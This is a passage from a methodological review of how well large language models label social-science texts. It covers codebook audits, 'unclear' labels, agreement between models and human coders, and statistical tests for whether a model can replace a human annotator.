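The estimate for the complete codebook is too high because the violent events stay in the comparison group and lower its average. Halterman and Keith call this estimate unbiased, which fits their equations only if the regression also controls for violence, or if the target is the estimate that expert labels for all 10,000 documents would give. Including the violent protests happens to bring the estimate closer to 1, because two errors partly cancel out. The bias therefore depends on which events an incomplete definition includes and how those events affect the outcome. The argument about correction still holds, since a correction can only bring the estimate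 into line with the human labels.

The bias therefore remains only if the human labels have the same gap. Suppose expert coders exclude violent events by an unwritten convention, but the codebook given to the LLM does not mention violence. The correction would then move the LLM's estimate to the experts' figure. Halterman and Keith class such estimates as unbiased in their summary table but as biased in their text. The table is right if the experts apply the intended rule consistently. Halterman and Keith still advise against relying on an unwritten rule, because other people could not reproduce the labels from the codebook.

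It is also hard to know when a codebook is complete. Halterman and Keith propose that it should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and that two experts who use it independently should agree almost perfectly. The released credit-claiming codebook has an alpha of 0.43, which clearly falls short of that level of agreement.

But the incomplete codebook in the simulation would pass this test, because both experts would include every violent event and agree on all 10,000 documents. Someone still has to think of violence and ask whether it matters in order to find the gap.

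### A five-step audit

Tai and Li propose an audit to find out whether a model's errors come from the model, the codebook or the reference labels. They tested it on the credit-claiming codebook and the codebook on political violence in Pakistan, using Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator. The steps below use the Pakistan results as an example.

1. **Find the weak categories.** The researcher has the model label a development set, here 573 reports with reference labels, and computes precision, recall and F1 for each category. A category needs review if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and that gap is clearly not zero. "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404. Government attacks on civilians had the largest gap, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.
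2. **Locate the errors.** A table of reference labels against model labels shows which categories the model confuses. Of the 50 reports with the reference label "Other", Llama labelled 21 correctly, 15 as "Assassination" and 6 as "Terrorism".
3. **Identify the source.** For each common error, the researcher reads five to ten reports alongside the relevant codebook entries.
4. **Revise the codebook.** The researcher rewrites an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the errors under review, and makes one revision at a time.
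5. **Test the revisions on new texts.** The model labels a held-out set, here 1,045 other reports, with the original codebook and each revised version. The prompt and settings stay the same, and the results do not lead to further rewriting.

In the third step, Tai and Li distinguish four possible sources of error:

| Source | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The codebook clearly supports the reference label | Improve the model or prompt |
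| Reference-label problem | The codebook clearly supports the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels | Re-examine the reference labels |
| Codebook defect | The entries are incomplete, ambiguous or in conflict, but the existing concept settles the case | Clarify the wording |
| Substantive question | Settling the case would require a new criterion | Ask experts in the subject to decide |

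The diagnosis is a judgement and can be uncertain, as one of Tai and Li's examples shows. They attribute the errors in the category of government attacks on civilians to inconsistent reference labels. As evidence, they list six very similar reports in which security forces destroy the hideouts or houses of suspected militants and other outlaws. Three are labelled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on non-state combatants. They also mention a seventh report, labelled as an attack on civilians, which an earlier error analysis had flagged as suspect.

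All three reports with the combatant label describe attacks from the air, while none of the four with the civilian label mentions aircraft. With so few examples, this could be a coincidence, or the original coders may have followed a convention they never wrote down. In that case, the labels are consistent and the codebook is incomplete. The released text doesn't show which explanation is right, but the original coders might know.

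### "Other" or "Assassination"?

Tai and Li found more obvious defects in the Pakistan project's codebook. The original entry for "Other" covered incidents that were "not easily categorized", including those where the source of the violence was unclear. It also covered events that did not fit the other categories, but listed only five of the eleven. The definition of "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, yet a clarification applied the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence".

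Suppose a report says only that villagers found a man shot dead beside a road. The source of the violence is unclear, which points to "Other", but the body has bullet wounds, which points to "Assassination". The model has to choose one label, and either choice goes against part of the codebook.

Tai and Li first rewrote "Other" to state when it applies. Either the report has too little information about the attacker and the target to assign another category, or the event falls outside all of them. They then limited the clause about bodies to cases in which the report indicates that someone singled out the victim, for example by attacking them at home. Other unexplained bodies now belong in "Other". These are Llama's F1 scores on the held-out reports:

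| | Original codebook | "Other" revised | "Other" and "Assassination" revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| All categories (macro F1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The total gain for "Other" was 0.106, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.185. Classification of riots also improved, although Tai and Li did not edit the entry for riots. The original list of five categories had left out riots, and under the new text for "Other", a clash between groups is a riot even if it is not political. The overall score hardly changed, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

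Llama-3.3-70B, which rarely followed the reassigned definitions in Mishra and colleagues' audit, did respond here to changes that were compatible with the label names.

A second model, Gemma-4-31B, labelled nine of the 50 "Other" reports in the development set as "Assassination", and all nine were among the fifteen that Llama had mislabelled in the same way. The revisions written for Llama also raised Gemma's F1 for "Other" on the held-out reports, from 0.456 to 0.509. The shared errors suggest a problem in the codebook or the reference labels, though the two models could also have learned the same everyday meaning of "assassination" from similar training.

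Fine-tuning does not necessarily fix such a category. On the development set, the Mistral-7B model that Halterman and Keith had fine-tuned for *Codebook LLMs* had a higher macro F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.787 against 0.753), but its F1 for "Other" was only 0.232. An unclear boundary may be one reason. Another may be that "Other" makes up 6.5% of the full collection, as models often learn rare categories poorly.

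Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows only that the model's labels match the reference labels more closely, not that the revised definition is better. Their revision also reverses part of the original text, which explicitly counted bodies with bullet wounds as assassinations. They justify the change by the definition's requirement of deliberate targeting, and the higher F1 suggests that the original coders often followed a similar rule. But a specialist on Pakistan might still have good reason to count such bodies as assassinations.

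A rule about aircraft would fit the labels of all seven reports about destroyed hideouts and houses, so it might well raise F1, even though whether an attack harms civilians does not depend on whether soldiers use a helicopter or a bulldozer. Tai and Li suggest a stronger test: having people apply the original and revised codebooks independently. This would show whether the new wording helps people reach the same labels, although experts would still have to decide what the category should mean.

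### A revision that helped one model and hurt another

Tai and Li found two conflicting rules in the credit-claiming codebook. One classifies a statement as "descriptive" if it expresses a desired outcome, such as something Europe "must" or "should" do. The other allows leaders to claim or share credit for future outcomes as well as past ones. A leader who says "Thanks to our proposal, Europe should have a common border force next year" would fall under both rules.

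Llama overused "descriptive". Of the 70 development-set statements it gave that label, 29 had a different reference label. Tai and Li's revised definition counts a statement as descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. This helped Llama on held-out statements but not Gemma, whose main problem was that it often chose "credit claiming" when a leader credited both the national government and the EU, as Rajoy arguably did.

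Tai and Li therefore wrote another revision for Gemma. It assigns statements to "credit sharing" if they credit the same outcome to both sides, even when leaders emphasise their own contribution. If the EU appears only as the place where the leader won something, the statement remains "credit claiming". They tested the new text on both models:

| Held-out F1 | Original codebook | "Descriptive" revised | Joint-credit rule added |
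|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, credit sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.624 |
| Llama, all categories | 0.651 | 0.679 | 0.644 |
| Gemma, credit sharing | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.645 |
| Gemma, all categories | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

The joint-credit rule improved Gemma's results but made Llama's slightly worse overall than with the original codebook. Tai and Li explain that Llama did not tend to treat joint credit as self-credit, as Gemma did. It applied the new rule too broadly and labelled too many statements "credit sharing". They recommend testing each revision with the model that will do the labelling.

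This revision may not belong in the audit. Tai and Li say the codebook never specified how to treat joint credit, so adding a rule for it looks more like settling a substantive question than clarifying existing text. They kept the revision separate from the main sequence. If two projects each adjusted the rule to suit their own model, they could end up with different definitions of credit sharing under the same name.

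### Forced choice and the "unclear" option

Halterman and Keith use the term "silent failure" for a plausible label that hides an undecided case. One of their examples of a skipped definition is an earlier study, which they wrote with others, of police conduct during communal violence in India. The study used an entailment model to find reports that police had failed to intervene, but never defined intervention. If a report said that officers arrived after the violence had ended, for instance, the model would still return a score, and the score would not show the researchers that they needed to decide whether arriving late counted as intervening.

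Suppose a codebook's definition of protest clearly covers 20 of 100 reports, clearly excludes 60 and leaves 20 undecided. A model that must answer yes or no could label anywhere from 20 to 40 reports as protests, depending on how it treats the undecided ones. If it treats them the same way every time, researchers will not discover the ambiguity by repeating the prompt. With an "unclear" option, the model would ideally label 20 reports as protests, 60 as not protests and 20 as unclear. Researchers could examine the unclear reports, then give the range from 20% to 40% or write a rule that narrows it. In Mamaev and colleagues' study, the "indeterminate" labels left an even wider range for some definitions of protest.

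"Unclear" can cover several problems with different remedies. If the report omits a fact that the definition requires, another report of the same event might supply it. If the codebook has no rule for the case, researchers need to write one, and if two rules conflict, they need to choose between them. Asking the model which condition it could not resolve would help researchers tell these problems apart, though they should check its answers against the text.

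*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research papers, recorded the evidence, a reason and a confidence judgement for every label, and flagged borderline cases. It also fixed the codebook's definitions and boundary rules before producing the final labels.

A leftover category is a poor substitute for an "unclear" label. The original "Other" category in the Pakistan codebook combined violence from an unknown source with injuries from unexploded ordnance, which may be clear events that fit no other category. Tai and Li's revision states both conditions but gives them the same label, so the number of "Other" events still does not show how many reports lacked information. "Descriptive" is even less suitable, because it implies that a leader gave nobody credit or blame. A model that uses it for doubtful cases will make leaders appear more neutral than they were.

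When a project has only forced labels, disagreement between models can help locate undecided cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts overall but only 60% of those on which LLMs disagreed strongly. But this method misses cases where the models assign the same label. Comparing Llama and Gemma would not have flagged the nine reports that both labelled "Assassination" instead of "Other".

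An "unclear" option also complicates evaluation. If the reference labels allow only yes or no, every "unclear" answer on a protest lowers recall, even if the codebook leaves the case undecided. Researchers therefore need reference labels that include "unclear", or separate figures for how often the model abstains and how accurate its other labels are. None of these studies compares the same model with and without the option, so it is uncertain how often a model would answer "unclear" in difficult cases that the codebook does decide.

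Before labelling begins, a project has to decide which cases count as unclear, who reviews them and how to count any that remain unresolved. Reviewers can turn their decisions into written rules, but the model must then relabel the earlier texts. Otherwise the dataset would mix labels from before and after each new rule, and an apparent change in the number of protests could come from a change in the codebook.

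## How closely model labels agree with human labels

Researchers usually judge an LLM annotator by how often its labels match those of people who applied the same codebook. This agreement rate depends on the model, but also on how much training the people had, how clear the codebook was and which texts the researchers counted.

### ChatGPT and crowd workers in 2023

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is an early and widely cited comparison of an LLM with crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for a fee. It covers 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, which is how social media platforms decide which posts to remove or flag. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to the topic, what stance it took on a US internet law, and which of fourteen policy frames it used. ChatGPT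 (gpt-3.5-turbo) and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received the same written instructions.

On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. At those rates, labelling every document once would cost under $19 with ChatGPT and roughly $550 with crowd workers.

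Labels can be much more accurate than those of crowd workers and still contain many errors. On the simplest task, sorting texts into relevant and irrelevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 83% on tweets by members of the US Congress to 59% on content moderation tweets from January 2023. Many of the tweets it mislabelled in the 2023 sample were about the suspension of particular users. Gilardi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples in the prompt, but another cause could be that their instructions for this task mention platform rules, government regulation and flagging, but not suspensions.

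Gilardi and colleagues trained three political science students to produce the reference labels. Two students labelled each text, and the researchers computed accuracy only on the texts where both chose the same label. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average, so the accuracy figures typically exclude about a fifth of the texts, the ones most likely to lie near a category boundary.

For example, suppose two students label 1,000 tweets as relevant or irrelevant and agree on 790, and a model matches their shared label on 80% of those. On the other 210, the model's label matches exactly one of the two students, so it agrees with a randomly chosen student half the time. Its agreement with a single student over all 1,000 tweets is therefore 0.79 × 80% + 0.21 × 50%, or about 74%. The same calculation applies to crowd workers, so if ChatGPT led them by 25 points on the 790 tweets, its lead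 on all 1,000 would be about 20 points, and both would score lower.

Gilardi and colleagues report that they tried to have people label the news articles by stance, topic and policy frame but failed, because the articles were mostly about platforms' policies and actions and criticism of them. Without usable human labels, the study has no accuracy figures for ChatGPT on these difficult tasks.

### Why two matching runs can both be wrong

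Gilardi and colleagues also had ChatGPT label every text more than once. Two runs agreed on 91% of texts at the default setting and 97% at a less random one, while two trained students agreed on 79% and two crowd workers on 56%.

These percentages measure different things. Two students who agree have each read the text and separately reached the same conclusion. Two runs of ChatGPT use the same weights and the same prompt, so any misreading that comes from the model's training is likely to appear in both. The closest human equivalent would be one student labelling the same texts twice. Runs can also agree perfectly when many of the labels are wrong, as they would for a program that labelled every text "relevant".

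Making a model less random can make its errors more consistent. The setting that Gilardi and colleagues changed, called temperature, controls how strongly the model favours the most probable token. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a tweet is relevant but the model gives "irrelevant" a probability of 0.7 and "relevant" 0.3, lowering the temperature makes the model choose the wrong label more often.

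| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "irrelevant" (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.986 |
| Probability of "relevant" (right) | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Probability that two runs agree | 0.58 | 0.97 |

At the lower temperature, the two runs almost always agree but are almost always wrong. If the model had favoured the right label, lowering the temperature would have made it more accurate. Gilardi and colleagues found that tasks with higher agreement tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation was modest (0.36).

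Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, though different models can make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models label texts from finance, law and biomedicine, read one another's reasoning and then label again. By the last round, the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets. Accuracy also rose, but the groups sometimes settled on a wrong label even when one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, sometimes even when they were right.

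### Fourteen political science studies, labelled again

Crowd workers are a low standard for comparison, so Nakamura and colleagues compared LLMs with attentive, educated coders. They took 13 studies from three leading political science journals and added one on climate change as a security threat, because they expected this specialised concept to be hard for LLMs. From each study they chose one category and 100 random texts. Three people and 13 models labelled each text as belonging to the category or not. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026.

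The three people worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases. How well they agreed depended heavily on the category, as these six examples show:

| Category | Same label, average pair of coders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning in a laboratory election | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Gun control in editorials and letters | 72.0% | 0.41 |
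| Commercial issues in interviews with diplomats | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans in newspapers | 70.0% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric in parliament | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The diplomats' interviews have a lower alpha than the gun control texts despite much higher raw agreement, because few interviews were about commercial issues. The coders agreed on emotive rhetoric no more often than expected by chance. Their codebook defined it as language that draws an emotional response "beyond literal policy content" and called strong language without clear emotional intent a borderline case. Neither phrase helps much in deciding how to label an angry speech about hospital funding.

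Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into two groups of seven at an alpha of 0.4 and compared each model with each person:

| | Average alpha between people | Alpha between models and people, without Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

When people agreed less with one another, models also agreed less with people. Only Mistral-7B, the oldest model, fell clearly behind. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent LLMs and people are "observationally equivalent", meaning that their patterns of agreement do not distinguish them. This is a fair description of the best models, but on the more reliable tasks a model with an alpha of 0.47 was still well below the human average of 0.61.

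On the less reliable tasks, every model except Mistral-7B agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This can happen when a model's labels are close to the most common human reading of each text. Suppose each person gives that reading 80% of the time, independently of the others. In a task with two labels, two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of texts, while a model that always gives the common reading agrees with each person on 80%. Such a model may be a better coder than the people, or it may only be more conventional, since the common reading can be wrong.

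### Disagreement on the same texts

Two coders can have the same overall level of agreement and still find different texts difficult. To test whether the same texts were difficult for models and people, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human coder at a time and divided the texts by whether the other two agreed. For each group of texts, they then checked how often the models matched the coder set aside.

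On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the person who had been set aside on about 89% of texts where the other two people agreed and 66% of texts where those two disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The set-aside person's labels weren't used to sort the texts into these two groups, so the drop is good evidence that some texts are hard for both people and models.

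The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. If a share p of the models answers "yes", two models drawn at random, with replacement, give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). On the more reliable tasks, this probability averaged 0.075 when the people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. A division of 11 to 2 among 13 models gives a probability of 0.26.

Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies. The specialists agreed with one another just as often as the three original coders did, and their agreement fell just as sharply on the texts on which the models disagreed.

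Crowd workers did worse, as they had in 2023. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 of them and gave each one the codebook for a single task and 20 texts, half of them easy, meaning that the models agreed, and half hard. In the two studies with specialists, the crowd workers matched the three coders on 66% of the easy texts, while the models matched them on 96%. This choice of texts favoured the models, but it does not explain why crowd workers so often differed from the coders on texts where the models and coders almost always agreed.

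Nakamura and colleagues tested whether clearer rules reduce disagreement, using advice to US leaders during Cold War crises that was labelled for discussion of an adversary's domestic politics. They added a clearer definition, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases, and then everyone labelled the same 100 texts again. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with people, although Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

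The three coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, so some of their improvement could come from memory or from a shared understanding they developed while writing. The models had no such advantage, yet most of the recent ones also improved, which suggests that the wording itself helped, at least on this task.

### How much the people and codebooks mattered

The main weakness of the comparison is its human benchmark. The three coders were the study's authors, PhD students in political science who were not specialists in all 14 subjects and knew what the study was testing. They did no training or pilot round for the tasks. Only three of the 14 tasks reached the usual minimum alpha of 0.667, and only one reached 0.8. Matching these coders is easier than matching a good coding team, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark probably understates what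 trained coders would achieve. Hunter's trained coders, for example, agreed far better than independent coders who had only his released codebook.

Nakamura and colleagues deliberately did not train their coders, because training could have taught them conventions that were missing from the codebook and so unavailable to the models. *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, by Yang and colleagues, is mainly about how the choice of model affects later estimates. Its coders, however, labelled 20 texts together and settled their disagreements before labelling the rest, according to Nakamura and colleagues. A comparison with untrained coders tests whether people and models read the same instructions alike. A project deciding whether to hire and train coders needs a comparison with trained ones, because it would be paying for the training too.

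Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so GPT-5.5 drafted new ones from the articles, and Nakamura and colleagues checked and corrected them. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models compared. Rules that a language model drafts may be easier for language models to apply, and rules of no more than ten words may leave out distinctions that the original researchers considered important.

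Nakamura and colleagues ran several checks on these problems. In three of the 14 studies, they could compare their labels with those of the original annotators, and they found no sign that they disagreed with them more than they disagreed with one another. They also repeated the comparison on three other datasets with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written:

| | Original annotators with one another | The three new coders with one another | Best models with original annotators |
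|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and social policy in British manifestos | 0.45 | 0.51 | about 0.44 |
| Nostalgia in European manifestos | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | not available | not reported here | 0.64 to 0.67 |

The British and European results support the main finding, because the best models agreed with the original annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another. The Pakistan result is more surprising, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three new coders averaged only 0.46 with those labels.

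The models may have been better at keeping track of 12 categories and their exclusions. But the texts were summaries that the original annotators had written, not newspaper reports, and someone who has decided that an event is an assassination may describe it in words that suggest one. Models may be especially good at picking up such cues. The dataset has also been available for years, so the models may have been trained on some of it. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these explanations.

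### Agreement on other tasks

Other studies compare people and models on very different material, and their results vary more than the political science averages suggest. Many use Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders agree perfectly.

In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used stories that children and adults told from a series of pictures. Coders checked each story for 17 elements, such as a character's goal, attempt and outcome. In one story a dog steals sausages from a boy's bag. "Wanted to eat the sausages" is a goal, "was grabbing" them is an attempt and "ate" them is an outcome.

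Two trained coders reached a kappa of 0.872 on 64 stories. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.794 with them, and a much smaller model that can run on a local computer averaged 0.530. The average for each model hides large differences between elements:

| Element | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 with people | Qwen3 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Location | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
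| Outcome | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Goal | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mental state that starts an episode | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Attempt | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Attempts were hard for both people and models to label, which is consistent with the category itself being difficult. Location was easy for people and Qwen3, but DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, did poorly on it. A project that chose a model by its average score alone would pick DeepSeek-R1, even if it mainly needed to know where the stories took place. The researchers had the model label all 414 stories and then had people check each one, which took about 24 hours in total instead of an estimated 69.

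Human labels were a much less certain standard in Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, where 24 linguistics students classified sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or evaluated a thing. The students did not reach high agreement. The models' labels matched a senior researcher's more closely than the students' labels did, and the best F1, after fine-tuning, was 0.77.

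This does not show that models are better than trained people at the task. Most of the students were not native English speakers, and the course left no time for the rounds of discussion that earlier work recommends. The senior researcher alone produced the reference labels for 440 sentences. Without a second expert's labels, nobody can tell how close an F1 of 0.77 is to the level of agreement between experts.

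In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had coders match phrases in car advertisements to a list of about 16 possible features from the manufacturer's catalogue. Kappa was slightly higher between a person and a Gemini model (0.682) than between two people (0.641). But the human-model figure comes from 1,301 records and the human-human figure from 108 tasks that two people had done, so the texts may have differed in difficulty. The researchers had also developed the model's prompt on those 1,301 records, which could make agreement there higher than on new records. They claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

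The study also examined what the human disagreements consisted of, which kappa does not measure. In 53% of cases, two people chose exactly the same features or both chose none. In most of the others, one person linked features that the other left out. Catalogues often list the same feature under two names, so a person who ticks one and a person who ticks both may have understood the advertisement the same way. A rule for handling duplicates would remove this kind of disagreement.

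Subject area is a poor predictor of how well a model will label text. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the best individual non-reasoning model reached 86.5% accuracy on one legal dataset, but none exceeded 47.5% on the other. Ul Haq and colleagues found that models came within 3% of human-level annotation when tagging names in news text, but were much weaker at finding skills that job advertisements only imply.

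Low human scores can also make a model look better than it is. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had people redo tasks from existing benchmarks and scored their answers against the benchmarks' reference labels. On the tasks that both did, nine LLMs averaged 76.1% and people 81.2%. When classifying emotions, however, people matched only 45.8% of the reference labels and agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.39). A model that scored 60% on that task would beat the human score, but it might do so by reproducing the habits of whoever labelled the benchmark. The samples were also small, with at most 48 texts per classification task.

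### Testing whether a model can replace a person

A researcher with a kappa of 0.79 for the model and 0.87 for people still has to decide whether the gap is small enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and colleagues, proposes a statistical test for this decision. The test needs labels from several people on the same modest sample of texts, and it does not need reference labels. It works as follows:

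1. Set one person aside, say Ana.
2. For each text, compute the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as Ana, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is greater than Ana's rate minus a margin ε. The margin represents how much agreement the project will give up for a faster and cheaper annotator.
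5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla have labelled the same 100 texts. Ana and the model match Boris and Carla equally well on 80 texts, Ana matches them better on 12, and the model matches them better on 8. Ana's rate, the share of texts on which she matches them at least as well as the model does, is 92%. The model's rate is 88%, which is 4 points lower.

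With a margin of 0.10, a one-sided paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the model does not beat Ana at the usual 5% level. The observed gap is within the margin, but 100 texts are too few to rule out a true gap of 10 points. With a margin of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.008, so the model beats her. Because the choice of margin can reverse the decision, researchers should make it before they see the results.

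Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six LLMs. Some models passed on some datasets, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, look at the whole group instead. They compute alpha for the human annotators, then recompute it with the model's labels in place of one person's, doing this for each person in turn. To estimate how much alpha varies by chance, they resample the texts with replacement hundreds of times, using the same samples for the human and mixed groups. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference between the two groups' alphas larger than some tolerance in either direction.

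On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to a person (p = 0.004). On PolitiFact, which concerns the truthfulness of political statements, the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data could not rule out a difference larger than the tolerance, but this does not prove that the model differed from people.

Both methods are awkward to use when many annotators have each labelled only a few texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) addresses this by drawing a fixed number of human labels for each text, regardless of who gave them, and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if these mixed sets of labels agree nearly as well as the all-human sets, or better. About 100 texts are often enough for the test. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

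### What equal agreement can hide

Passing such a test is good evidence that, on texts like those in the sample, the model's labels agree with people's about as well as another person's would. The evidence is weaker when the people barely agree with each other. The three coders of emotive rhetoric had an alpha of about zero, so replacing one of them with a coin toss would leave alpha about the same, and with enough texts the coin toss would pass. The test therefore makes sense only after people have shown that they can apply the codebook.

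Equal agreement can also hide different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports describe protests. A person misses 25 of them and wrongly includes 25 other reports, with no particular pattern. A model misses 50 protests, all of them strikes, and makes no other errors. Each is right on 95% of the reports, but the person counts 200 protests and the model counts 150. If strikes became more common, the model would miss a growing number of protests. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the labels separately for each kind of event, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues did for each element of a story.

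Agreement between a model and human annotators does not show that the human labels are correct, because a model that misreads the codebook in the same way as the annotators will also agree with them. Some disagreements between annotators may also reflect lasting differences in how they read a text, which a single model label cannot represent.

Finally, these tests replace one person in a group, while a project that has a model label its whole collection replaces everyone. Suppose three people each mislabel 10% of texts in a two-label task, independently. Their majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time, because at least two of them must mislabel the same text. A model that also mislabels 10% is as accurate as any one of them, but if it makes the same mistakes on every run, a majority vote over three runs is still wrong 10% of the time.

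## What a single label hides when people read a text differently

When two of three coders choose the same label, a project usually keeps it and discards the third coder's label. This is reasonable if the third coder made a mistake. But if the text supports both readings, the majority label hides disagreement among careful readers. An LLM annotator that returns one label per text doesn't record any disagreement in the first place.

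### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is only noise. They used the task that entailment classifiers perform, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fifty crowd workers rated each of about 500 sentence pairs. The workers assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider between "definitely false" and "definitely true" to show how likely this made the second. The researchers then removed workers whose ratings rarely matched anyone else's, leaving 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

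If people understand a pair in the same way and differ only through carelessness, their ratings should form one cluster around the right answer, while two interpretations should produce two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then compared how well the models predicted the ten ratings, since a second cluster that had appeared by chance would not improve the predictions.

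Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where extra clusters affected the prediction, they usually improved it. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something means doing it forcefully.

Missing context does not seem to cause the disagreement. In another experiment, people compared single words, sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could make ratings noisier, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory. But tiredness alone should not produce separate clusters of ratings, and the evidence for such clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

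The workers had only brief instructions and three examples, because the study was about the inferences people make without much guidance. It shows that people differ by default, but not that they would still differ after studying a detailed codebook.

### One rule for everyone, or each person's own judgement

Whether a project should try to remove these differences depends on what the researchers want to know. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one rule from the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule needs revising. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgements, and disagreement is part of the result.

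The same prompt can be understood either way. Suppose a woman posts her opinion of a football match and someone replies, "Go back to your knitting, grandma." Of ten people asked "Is this reply hateful?", six answer yes and four answer no.

Some of them may have applied a standard, such as the short definition Röttger and colleagues used, in which hate speech is abuse that targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one. Others may have reported how the reply made them feel. If the researchers wanted annotators to apply a rule, they have to find out whether four people misapplied it or whether it does not cover mild insults about age and sex. If they wanted to know how people react, the 60% figure answers their question. An LLM's "yes" is harder to interpret, because it could also be a prediction of what most people would say.

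More specific wording separates these questions. The first two versions below are adapted from Röttger and colleagues' prompts.

| What the project wants | Question |
|---|---|
| One rule applied (prescriptive) | Does this reply meet the criteria below? Disregard whether you personally find it hateful. |
| A person's own view (descriptive) | Do you personally feel this reply is hateful? Disregard what other people might think. |
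| A model's estimate of people's views | What percentage of adults in the UK would personally find this reply hateful? |

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 60 British crowd workers, in three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets, on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
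|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition made none. People who had only the short definition tended to disagree on the same tweets as people who gave their personal views, so they were probably relying on personal judgement too. The reference labels in many datasets come from people who saw only a one- or two-sentence definition, which is one reason a model can follow a definition and still be marked wrong.

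### Comparing a model with the whole distribution

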